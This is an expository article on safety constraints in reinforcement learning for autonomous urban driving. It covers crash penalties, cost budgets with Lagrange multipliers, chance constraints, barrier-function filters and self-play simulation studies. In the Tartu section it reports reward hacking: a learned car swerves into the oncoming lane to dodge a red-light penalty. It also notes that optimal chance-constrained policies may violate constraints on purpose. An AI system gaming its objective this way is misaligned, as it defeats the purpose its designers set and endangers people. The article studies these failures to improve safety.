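# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning for urban driving: barrier functions, chance constraints and risk limits

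## What it means to put a safety constraint on a learning driver

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high scores become more frequent. Researchers use it to teach cars to drive in traffic, where some errors are collisions. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent these errors, or at least limit them, by placing constraints on the driving. These constraints range from mild discouragement to mathematically proven guarantees.

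### The learning loop in a left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car at a junction without traffic lights turns across the path of oncoming cars. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a learning problem in a traffic simulator, with the same parts as nearly every study of this kind. At each time step the program receives the state, here 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. It responds with an action, a single number for how hard to accelerate or brake. It then receives a reward, which is the car's speed divided by ten, minus 1 if there is a collision. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network, and one attempt at the turn is an episode. Training lasted 1,000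 episodes, during which the algorithm kept shifting the policy towards actions that had led to more reward.

At the outset, the policy has no data on whether a four-second gap in oncoming traffic is long enough, or on any other gap. The algorithm therefore adds randomness to the actions, and the car sometimes goes when it should have waited. Without this exploration, the policy might settle on the first habit that earned a little reward, such as creeping forward behind everyone else, and never discover a better one. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a policy adapting to a new map in the ordinary way "learns to avoid collisions only by colliding". Learning this way is merely slow in a simulator, but it cannot be allowed on a street. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had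 already identified unconstrained exploration as the obstacle to using these methods where even a single failure is unacceptable.

### Why streets are harder than motorways

On a motorway the other road users are all vehicles, the lanes are orderly and everyone is going the same way. In town, paths cross, pedestrians and cyclists share the space, and drivers negotiate who goes first. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, sorted 21 driving behaviours along these lines and gave the unprotected left turn the highest safety load of them all. The car must keep its distance from oncoming traffic, avoid people on the crosswalk it is turning into, and hold a stable arc, all within the same few seconds. (The ranking is the judgement of three engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, who label it illustrative. It is not a crash statistic.)

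These demands can also conflict. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyclist who cuts in ahead of the car while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking hard protects the cyclist but risks a rear-end crash. Similar conflicts arise during learning. When the team gave a standard method a separate constraint for each kind of road user, the adjustments for two constraints often pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

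A parked van can also hide a pedestrian from the car until a second before she is in the lane, and no rule about distances can protect her while she is missing from the state.

Finally, other people react to what the car does. Whether an oncoming driver holds speed or yields depends partly on how the turning car behaves. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several motion planners in this situation. One never inferred the other driver's intention and ended in deadlock, and another waited needlessly for the oncoming car to pass. The paper's proposed planner had no collisions in 20 runs and deadlocked in 5% of them. This is encouraging, though 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate above 10%.

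### Four strengths of requirement

Let c be a cost that equals 1 at any step where the car hits something or comes too close, and 0 otherwise. Let r be the reward, t the time step, and γ a discount factor, at or just below 1, that gives later steps slightly less weight. E is the average over many episodes, and P is a probability. There are four common ways to require safe driving, each stricter in form than the one before.

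The simplest is a penalty in the reward. The policy maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − w·cₜ) ]

where w is a weight that the designer picks. This makes a crash expensive without forbidding it. If hurrying earns enough over many turns to pay for a rare collision, then the best policy by this formula hurries and sometimes collides. Lian and colleagues object that the formula mixes two different things, doing the task and staying safe, into one number.

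A limit on average cost keeps them apart. The policy maximises reward alone, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is a budget. The technical name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Many algorithms solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, which is in effect a penalty weight that rises for as long as the cost is over budget. Note what the budget permits. If a crash costs 1 and d is 0.01, then one crash in every hundred turns is, setting the discount aside, entirely within the rules.

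The third option limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

P[ the state is unsafe at some step t ≤ T ] ≤ δ

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that contain a violation, while an average-cost limit counts every step spent in violation. If a policy drives cleanly in 99 episodes out of 100 and stays too close to a cyclist for ten steps in the other, its probability of a violation is 1% and its average cost is 0.1 per episode. It therefore meets a chance constraint of 0.01 but exceeds a cost budget of 0.01 by a factor of ten.

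Meeting a cost limit can guarantee that a policy also meets a chance constraint. An episode with any violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality given in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to design a cost, assigning 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. Over the T+1 steps of an episode, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so a policy that keeps the average total at or below zero also keeps its probability of a violation at or below δ. This guarantee is exact without discounting and nearly exact when the discount factor γ is close to 1. The paper states that the two requirements are still not equivalent. In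 the cyclist example, some policies satisfy the chance constraint but fail the cost limit.

The strictest requirement has no averaging in it at all:

P[ cₜ ≤ ξ ] = 1, for every t

Here ξ is a threshold, which is 0 for the cost above. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee require a clearance of at least 10 centimetres from every other vehicle and 2 centimetres from the edge of the lane at every step, so even one breach in a million steps is a failure. Control barrier functions are a common tool for enforcing this kind of condition. They convert limits on where the car may be into limits on its next action.

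Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, group these into three levels of safety. A condition that must hold at every step is a hard constraint, a limit on probability is a probabilistic one, and both the penalty and the average-cost limit are soft. The average-cost limit counts as soft, even though it is written as a strict inequality, because it restricts only the average and an individual turn can still end badly. Real systems mix the levels. For example, a car's maximum steering angle is a hard limit, while keeping to the lane may be a soft one.

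People settle for soft constraints mostly because they require so little prior knowledge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that soft methods need no explicit model of the car or its surroundings, because the policy learns from experience what is dangerous. A hard guarantee requires a model to determine in advance which actions are dangerous.

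### In the objective, or between the policy and the car

A constraint can act in two places, one of which is the training objective. There it shapes what the policy learns, but nothing checks the policy's choices once training ends. For example, Lian and colleagues use a component to weigh one risk against another during training, then remove it before the car drives.

The constraint can also be applied between the policy and the vehicle, as a safety filter. The policy proposes a nominal action, the filter tests it, and the car carries out either that action or a safer one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish filters that replace an unsafe action with a fixed or random safe one from filters that move it to the nearest safe one. They also describe action masking, a variant that removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. A filter limits what the car does but does not by itself train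 the policy, which may keep proposing dangerous actions indefinitely.

A barrier condition can be used in a reward as well as in a filter. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) turns a condition normally used in a filter into a reward, which is 0 when the proposed action satisfies the condition and falls towards −1 as the violation grows. No filter runs afterwards, so the condition is a soft constraint, whereas in a filter it would be a hard one. Xu and Alrifaee's later work with Sayed used a barrier with a longer look-ahead as a reward in early training, as a filter on the finished policy, and as a filter inside the training loop when the policy moved to a new map. In that last case, the policy received a small penalty each time the filter intervened, so that it would learn to need the filter less.

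A mechanism that sits between the policy and the car may not be strict, either. Hu and colleagues use a learned model of the traffic to check each action at test time, and they add random noise to the action if the predicted risk is too high. This may well help, but it doesn't guarantee that the altered action is safe.

### Training, familiar roads, unfamiliar roads

Whether a constraint holds is really three questions, and they can have different answers for the same car.

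In Hu and colleagues' left-turn task with lighter traffic, an ordinary learner had about 167 collisions during training, while a learner with a limit on average cost had about 83. Both ended with a collision rate of 1%, so comparing only the finished policies would have missed the difference. In denser traffic, the constrained learner had more collisions during training (132 against 110) but a lower final collision rate (5% against 8%). Results varied widely between training runs, so the reversal may be chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a limit in the objective protects anyone during training.

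Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee report collision rates in all three situations for one set of policies, trained with the barrier-based reward on simulated copies of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Late in training, the policies collided 0.38 to 0.64 times per kilometre. Once they stopped exploring, the rate fell to 0.05 on the map they had trained on. On the other map it was 0.59, within the range seen during training, so a test on the familiar map alone would have made the reward look like a near-solution.

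Learned drivers did worse on unfamiliar roads in three recent studies, but the size of the drop varied widely. In *CORAL* (2026), a policy trained in one simulated town drove in that town and seven others, all without other traffic. Its collision rate ranged from 1% to 25% depending on the town. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that three learned drivers completed, on average, only 6% to 14% of their routes in four unfamiliar towns. In *Fail2Drive* (2026), a combined measure of driving quality and success fell by an average of 16.3% for seven learned driving models on routes that differed from training. The studies use different tasks and measures, so averaging their results would not make sense.

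Unfamiliar drivers can matter as much as unfamiliar roads. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the simulation and so practises against copies of itself. In 1,000 crowded scenes, such a policy scored 59 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, 45 among cars that follow a standard rule-based model, and 37 among replayed recordings of human drivers. The last test is harsh because the replayed cars do not react to anything. The score drops to zero for failing to reach the goal as well as for causing a crash, so it does not measure safety alone.

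A constraint can also appear to hold because the car has stopped driving, so a violation rate means little without some measure of progress. In a simulated racing task in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a learner with a cost limit grossly exceeded that limit in only 2% of episodes on new maps, but it made almost no forward progress. It earned a reward of about 0.1, compared with about 40 in training.

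### What a guarantee depends on

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee put a filter behind much worse policies, which had crashed more than twice per kilometre in training, and collisions fell to zero on both the familiar and the unfamiliar map. They also prove that the filter must keep the car safe, but the proof, like every proof of this kind, holds only under certain conditions. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Such guarantees usually depend on four assumptions.

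The vehicle model must be accurate. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee use a simplified model with two wheels instead of four, and their guarantee covers that model at instants 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between those instants. If the road is icy and the real car brakes less sharply than the model, the proof no longer applies to that car, though it is still valid for the model.

Perception must also be accurate. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the full state can be observed to within a known error. The roundabout and intersection study assumes that vehicles broadcast their positions and routes to one another without delay, which avoids the problem of the parked van blocking the view.

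The car must also start from a safe state, meaning one from which it can still avoid a collision. Braking at 6 m/s², the strongest deceleration that Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee allow, a car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead in a narrow lane, no filter can prevent a collision, even though none has happened yet. From a safe start, a good filter must ensure that the car can still avoid a collision at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

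Last, other road users must behave within known bounds. In the study by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, every automated vehicle cooperates. The usual approach with human drivers is to assume limits on how hard they can accelerate or swerve and plan for everything within those limits. Limits wide enough to include the drivers who cause accidents can leave the car waiting indefinitely at a junction. For this reason, according to Krasowski and colleagues, practitioners often weaken the goal to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a crash that another road user makes unavoidable does not count against the car. For example, a car still meets this weaker goal if it has stopped correctly in the junction and a speeding driver hits it.

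## Crash penalties and limits on average cost

The most obvious way to train a car not to crash is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this stops working when accidents are as rare as they should be. The penalty must then be enormous to influence what the car learns, but a penalty that large and rare makes the learning signal too noisy to use.

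### How large the penalty has to be

Take one left turn as an episode. A turn without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how promptly and smoothly the car completes it, and an accident earns −r. Suppose the designer will tolerate an accident in one turn in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had overtaking in mind and a p of 10⁻⁹, which makes the noise below a thousand times worse.)

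If an accident happens with probability p per turn and carries a penalty r, accidents lower the average reward by p·r per turn. With p at one in a million and r = 100, that is 0.0001. Driving a little more aggressively could easily gain 0.01 per turn in saved time, so an aggressive policy with this accident rate scores better than a careful policy with no accidents, and training moves towards it. The aggressive policy would still score better with nearly a hundred times as many accidents. For accidents to outweigh anything the car could gain in ordinary reward, p·r must be well above 1, so r must be well above 1/p, for example 10/p, which is 10 million.

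Now for the noise. The variance of the reward is its average square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone add p·r² to the average square, which comes to 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸. The average itself lies no further from zero than p·r + 1 = 11, so subtracting its square removes at most 121. That leaves

Var[R] ≈ p·r² = 100,000,000

whereas the variance without accidents is at most 1. Estimating a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes at most 100 turns without the accidents and 10 billion turns with them.

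During training, the crash penalty has no effect in the 99.9% of 1,000-turn batches that contain no accident. In a batch that does contain one, the average reward drops by 10,000, and the update makes every action the car took in the episode with the accident less likely, including the sensible ones.

The usual way to reduce noise in the signal is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the car would have earned on average anyway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the baseline would be just as noisy, because it would have to come from the same rare accidents. They add that at this value of p, a million turns pass on average before the first accident, a limit that no statistical technique removes.

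One remedy is to take safety entirely out of the learned part of the system. The learned policy outputs only a desired speed, a desired position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way to it, go first or stay clear of its path. A conventional optimiser then finds the trajectory that best fits these outputs without leaving the roadway or coming close to another vehicle's predicted path. Its developers tested this method with proprietary software on a merge where cars cross over from both sides, and they describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The method's safety also depends on how accurately it predicts the other vehicles' paths.

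The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two conditions that a designer can change. The first is that the car learns about danger only from accidents, although it can also learn from stopping a metre short of a cyclist. The second is that a million turns are too many to run, which is not true in a fast simulator.

### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, relied mostly on a large amount of simulated driving. They built Gigaflow, a simulator in which a single neural network drives up to 150 road users at a time, and trained that network with rewards and penalties alone, without a cost budget or a safety filter. A car earned points for reaching waypoints and lost them for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, harsh acceleration and a few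 other faults. Training covered 1.6 billion km, took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and cost less than $5 per million km. In a long simulated test afterwards, the cars drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents.

This is the best evidence against relying on the 2016 argument, but training still needed about 1/p samples, and Gigaflow supplied them. At one incident per 3 million km, even the finished policy would have had about 530 incidents over the 1.6 billion km of training. The true number must have been far higher, because the team deliberately kept the traffic dangerous. Each driver had a random weight on collisions, so some were reckless. Up to 5% of drivers were occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

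The team also had to deal with the weak learning signal between accidents. They measured each step's advantage, which is how much better or worse things turned out than a second network, the critic, had predicted. In orderly traffic the advantage is close to zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from the step. They discarded every step whose advantage was below 1% of the recent maximum, about 80% of the data on average, and training ran 2.3 times as fast. The critic's predictions also gave the policy a signal of danger well before any impact, because by the end of training the critic assigned low values to taking a corner too fast or standing still in front of a moving car.

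The 3 million km figure comes from a test under favorable conditions. The team reduced the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often, and set every driver to put safety first. For reference, they mention that Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, or as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. These figures are not directly comparable with the test result, because the cars in the test shared the road with copies of the same cautious driver.

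It is less clear how safely the policy drives among other drivers. On Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded real scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test amounts to less than about 4,400 km, or at best one avoidable, at-fault collision per 900 km. That is far short of 3 million km, but the scenes are full of merges, turns and recording errors, so the figure is not an estimate of the crash rate on ordinary roads.

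Even at this scale, the penalty for running red lights was not enough on its own. Waiting at a light delays every later reward, and discounting makes delayed rewards worth less, so if the light stays red long enough, the policy gets a higher return by driving through. The team therefore capped red lights at ten seconds during training, but the finished policy still coped with longer ones in the benchmarks.

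Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) later trained drivers in much the same way in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, giving 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracting 0.75 for a collision. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided. A scene lasts at most nine seconds, so this is about one collision per half hour of driving. Because of the p·r term, eliminating every remaining collision would raise the average reward by only about 0.003, so the reward gives almost no incentive to do so.

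Training a policy against copies of itself has a further weakness, since the copies may develop shared habits that no human has. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found a collision rate of 1.0% among copies but 2.7% among replayed human drivers, with an at-fault rate of 2.1% for the policy. They then penalised the policy for straying from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, but the share of cars leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

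In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training environment, adding randomly generated construction zones, crash sites and jaywalkers to real maps. They point out that Gigaflow's roads had none of these. On a standard benchmark of recorded city driving, their policy scored 94.19 out of 100 against Gigaflow's 93.8, and 99.02 against 98.4 on avoiding at-fault collisions. The collision score dropped to 95.5 on a set of 335 deliberately difficult scenes. It isn't clear how much self-play contributed to these results, because *DriveZero* (2026) reports that self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car.

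All of these policies receive the positions and speeds of other road users directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) argues that hardly any on-board sensors could supply this information. Early work on this problem includes *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which describes self-play from camera-like images.

A designer can also make the signal denser instead of collecting more of it. *DriveVLM-RL* scores at every step how risky the scene looks, and reports that the car learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero. In that test, however, the car still earned no further reward after a crash.

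### What worked and what failed in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), who want to put a self-play policy on the road, give the most useful account of self-play's limits in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The better one, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

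The car learned some sensible driving without being rewarded for it. In 128 staged turns that began in the wrong lane, it moved to the correct lane in all but one, though often only one to three seconds before a left turn. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts, two cars on a collision course never collided. On routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car hit vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did.

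On one set of CARLA routes, the Transformer had an overall driving score of 29 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow, and much of the gap came from red lights, stop signs and missed turns. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between CARLA's definition of a violation and their own. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty for crossing a line painted across the incoming lane by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This is reward hacking, behaviour that satisfies a reward as written but defeats its purpose. The team does not know why Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what appears to be a similar penalty.

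Stop sign violations had no penalty because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. Of 117 violations, 62% happened with nobody to yield to, 24% involved a car that yielded in the wrong place, and 14% were dangerous. In the staged junction encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in one encounter out of 63, so the cars were responding to each other and ignoring the right of way. That works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to have to brake.

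The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71%, and cut in front of them in 15%.

The study also measures the effect of a heavier penalty, which few studies do. Each simulated driver had its own random weights. Raising the weight on leaving the road helped up to about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but made no difference beyond that. For collisions, 49% of crashes involved a driver whose collision weight was below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's weight hardly mattered.

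Sisask and colleagues conclude that collisions are still too frequent for real traffic, and they expect to need explicit rewards for obeying traffic rules or some human data. They also assume that the car detects every object perfectly, but no car in Tartu will be able to do this.

### A budget instead of a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty requires the designer to guess the right weight, whereas in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the designer sets the budget d and leaves the weight to the algorithm. A CMDP adds a cost and a budget to the ordinary learning problem, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward and a discount factor. J_R(π) denotes the average total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) denotes its average total cost, so the limit is J_C(π) ≤ d.

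The usual way to solve a CMDP, and according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) the most common one in constrained reinforcement learning, is to combine both into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when the multiplier λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. If a policy is under budget, the best λ is 0 and L depends only on the reward. When the solution exactly meets the budget, λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost.

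In practice the two sides take turns. The car drives a batch of episodes, and the algorithm computes their average cost Ĵ. It then changes the multiplier by a small step size η,

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ĵ − d))

and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. With a budget of 25, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, a batch with an average cost of 40 raises λ to 0.65. If the next batch averages 32, λ goes up to 0.72. It keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the cost is back at 25.

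The main practical flaw of this update is that the penalty weight λ is highest when the cost has just fallen back to the budget. The policy keeps becoming more cautious, and the cost drops well below the budget. λ then slowly comes down, and the cost climbs again. Because λ rises only after the car has exceeded the budget, violations during training are part of how the update works.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep the average cost within budget at every update. It approximates the reward and the cost with simple functions that are accurate only near the current policy, and computes the best small step whose approximate cost is within budget. It then shortens that step, if necessary, until the estimated cost is within budget. Both the approximation and the cost estimate contain errors, so the method keeps to the budget only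 roughly.

Adam Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as a controller in 2020, rather like a thermostat. The plain update responds only to the accumulated excess. Their PID version adds a term for the present excess and a term for how fast the cost is changing, so that the price goes up as soon as the cost starts to rise and comes down sooner as well. (Other researchers have since used the first two of these terms for limits on probability.)

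*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares such controllers during training on simple simulated car tasks without traffic. On one task, the plain update of λ violated the constraint 90% of the time, the PID version 85%, and a newer controller that estimates and cancels disturbances 50%. On another, PID did slightly worse than the plain update, 53% against 47%, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Better control of λ clearly helps, but violating the constraint half the time is still far from safe exploration.

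### What an average permits

Suppose the multiplier keeps the average cost exactly at a budget of 1. One policy could meet this budget with a cost of 1 in every episode, and another with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest. If the two policies earn the same reward, the Lagrangian has the same value for both.

Two cars can have the same average cost per trip but drive very differently. If the cost counts the tenths of a second that a car spends too close to someone, a car that comes slightly too close for a tenth of a second on every trip has an average cost of 1. So does a car that keeps its distance for 99 trips and then has a disaster on the hundredth, spending ten seconds among pedestrians.

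The second policy is also harder to control. If each batch has 20 episodes, 82% of batches contain no disaster and have an average cost of 0, so λ falls. In a batch with one disaster, the average cost is 5, and λ rises by four times as much as it falls in a batch without one. The rises and falls cancel out over many batches, but most of the time the policy is training with a falling λ even though the danger remains.

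Real policies are more like the second kind. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving policies with a cost budget of 25 in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier update above with a standard learning algorithm. After training, they counted the episodes that went over budget and those whose cost exceeded four times the budget, which they call catastrophes. The last column shows results for a variant that adds a small reward whenever an image model classifies the scene as safe.

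| MetaDrive setting | Over budget | Catastrophes | Catastrophes with image reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: light traffic, small map | 18.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard: dense traffic, large map | 39.2% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

In all three settings, about four out of five episodes that went over budget with plain PPO-Lagrangian were catastrophes. The average cost does not show this. These policies also failed to meet the limit on average cost. If 31.6% of episodes cost more than 100 each, the mean is above 31.6 whatever the other episodes cost, and the same calculation for the medium setting gives a mean above 26. Both exceed the budget of 25. Even a policy that met the budget could have a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes.

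The test scenes came from the same pool as the training scenes, so these results are for familiar roads. A violation is also not the same as a crash here, because an episode with a short collision may have a cost below 25 and pass. In the dense-traffic left turn of Hu and colleagues, a learner with a cost limit didn't reach zero either. It still crashed in 5% of episodes, although that study used a different task and counted a different outcome.

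### Why the last violations remain

Crashes persist partly because the budget allows an average cost above zero. Once the average cost is below the budget, the penalty weight λ shrinks, and if λ reaches 0, the policy trains on reward alone until the average cost exceeds the budget again.

If the limit d is set to 0, λ can never decrease, because the estimated cost Ĵ is never negative and so neither is Ĵ − d. Each collision then makes the car permanently more cautious, including collisions it could not have avoided. For very rare accidents, λ must also become very large. It then plays the same role as the crash penalty r in the 2016 argument, and the variance grows with p·λ² just as it grew with p·r².

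A deeper problem is that collisions become too rare to learn from as the policy improves. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the usual driving benchmarks register a collision cost only at the moment of contact. They trained with batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes on the racing track they also used. When one episode in ten contains a collision, 88% of such batches include at least one. When one in a thousand does, only 2% of batches include any. In the other 98%, the measured cost is zero, λ falls, and the data do not distinguish a policy that keeps a safe distance from one that has been lucky. Constrained policy optimisation has the same problem despite its more sophisticated update, because it estimates the cost from the same batches.

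More informative costs might help when collisions are rare. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second constraint with its own multiplier, for which a network judges whether the next few steps stay out of danger, and reports a higher success rate in MetaDrive than earlier methods. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) replaces the single multiplier λ with a function λ(s), so that cost can be weighted more heavily at a busy crosswalk than on an empty street. Rewards that use barrier conditions also penalise the approach to a collision as well as the impact. All of these methods need a reliable sign of danger before contact, and a network that learns this sign from collisions alone still needs enough collisions to learn from.

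Tetteh and Fleming hoped that an image model could supply the warning, but when they tested this on the racing track, its danger score did not rise during the 40 steps before contact. They also fed the score, averaged over each batch, into the multiplier. They showed that even a perfect warning would be wasted there, because an average over 20,000 steps doesn't show when the danger arose and can only shift the budget slightly.

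The image reward reduced catastrophes by 12 percentage points in the hard MetaDrive setting but more than doubled them in the easy one. Catastrophe rates could differ by about 8 points between two sets of training runs even when the settings were the same. Some of the improvement in the hard setting may also come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes there had no cost and almost no return with the image reward, compared with 5.2% without it. On the racing track, no policy completed the first of seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and each method's average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance its cars covered.

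## Chance constraints: limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits the share of trips with a safety violation, rather than the average cost. Researchers use the term for three different limits, though, and a policy can satisfy one while far exceeding another.

### Per step, per trip, per budget

A per-step limit applies to each moment separately:

P[ sₜ is unsafe ] ≤ δ, for every t

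A joint limit applies to a whole horizon of N steps at once:

P[ sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ N ] ≤ δ

A budget limit applies to the total cost of the trip:

P[ Σ γᵗ cₜ > d ] ≤ δ

With 40-step trips and a δ of 0.001, a policy that is unsafe with probability 0.001 at every step satisfies the per-step limit. If every step is unsafe in the trips that contain a violation, those trips make up 0.1% of the total, and the policy also satisfies the joint limit. If each unsafe step falls in a different trip, 4% of trips contain a violation, which is 40 times the joint limit.

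In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain why per-step limits are popular anyway. When a task has no end, the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero, so no policy could satisfy a joint limit. They consider a joint limit more meaningful for a task that ends, as a left turn does.

A budget limit allows small violations. If c is 1 for every tenth of a second spent too close to someone, d is 5 and there is no discounting, a car may spend half a second too close on every trip. Setting d to 0 gives the joint limit again. With discounting, later violations count less. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a violation one minute into the trip counts about 0.2% as much as one at the start. The over-budget shares that Tetteh and Fleming counted in MetaDrive estimate the probability of exceeding such a budget.

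### Why the past matters

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards and costs step by step, so the best action depends only on the car's current state, not on how it got there. A limit on average cost fits this scheme. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that the average cost depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the transition probabilities are known, the problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

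Joint and budget limits do not fit the average-cost form. Suppose a car passes two cyclists, one after the other, and its budget allows one close pass per trip. Policy A passes only the first cyclist closely, and policy B only the second, so neither ever exceeds the budget. A blend that tosses a coin at each cyclist to decide which policy to follow still averages one close pass per trip, which meets an average-cost limit of 1, but a quarter of its trips contain two close passes. The acceptable policies therefore do not form a convex set, meaning a set in which every blend of two members is also a member. Without convexity, an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

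A joint limit is non-convex too. Steering left around a parked van may be safe, and so may steering right, but the average of the two steering angles leads into the van. Schmid and colleagues note that per-step limits are also non-convex. Only limits on the whole trip, however, depend on the past. In the street with two cyclists, a policy could stay within budget if its state included the first pass, but an ordinary state describes only the present traffic.

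Schmid and colleagues handle a joint limit by adding a single bit, b, to the state. It starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first unsafe step. The probability of a trip with no unsafe step is then the expected value of b at the end, so dynamic programming can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses an enlarged state to turn the problem into a linear program, which gives a provably optimal policy in finitely many computations.

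Once b is 0, the optimal policy incurs no penalty for further violations, so a car trained this way would have no reason to avoid a second pedestrian after hitting the first. Schmid and colleagues simulated a vehicle near a restricted area under two policies, each of which kept 90% of trips free of violations. The optimal policy had a lower average cost (7,260 against 7,580) because it drove on through the restricted area after entering it, while the other policy left as fast as it could. When every safe option has a high cost, the optimal policy may even violate the constraint on purpose, with probability up to the permitted δ.

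*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to fail by minimising only the cost of safe trips. In its example, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes gave up on a delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the new objective, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. However, the objective ignores everything that happens on a failed trip, so it still does not protect the second pedestrian.

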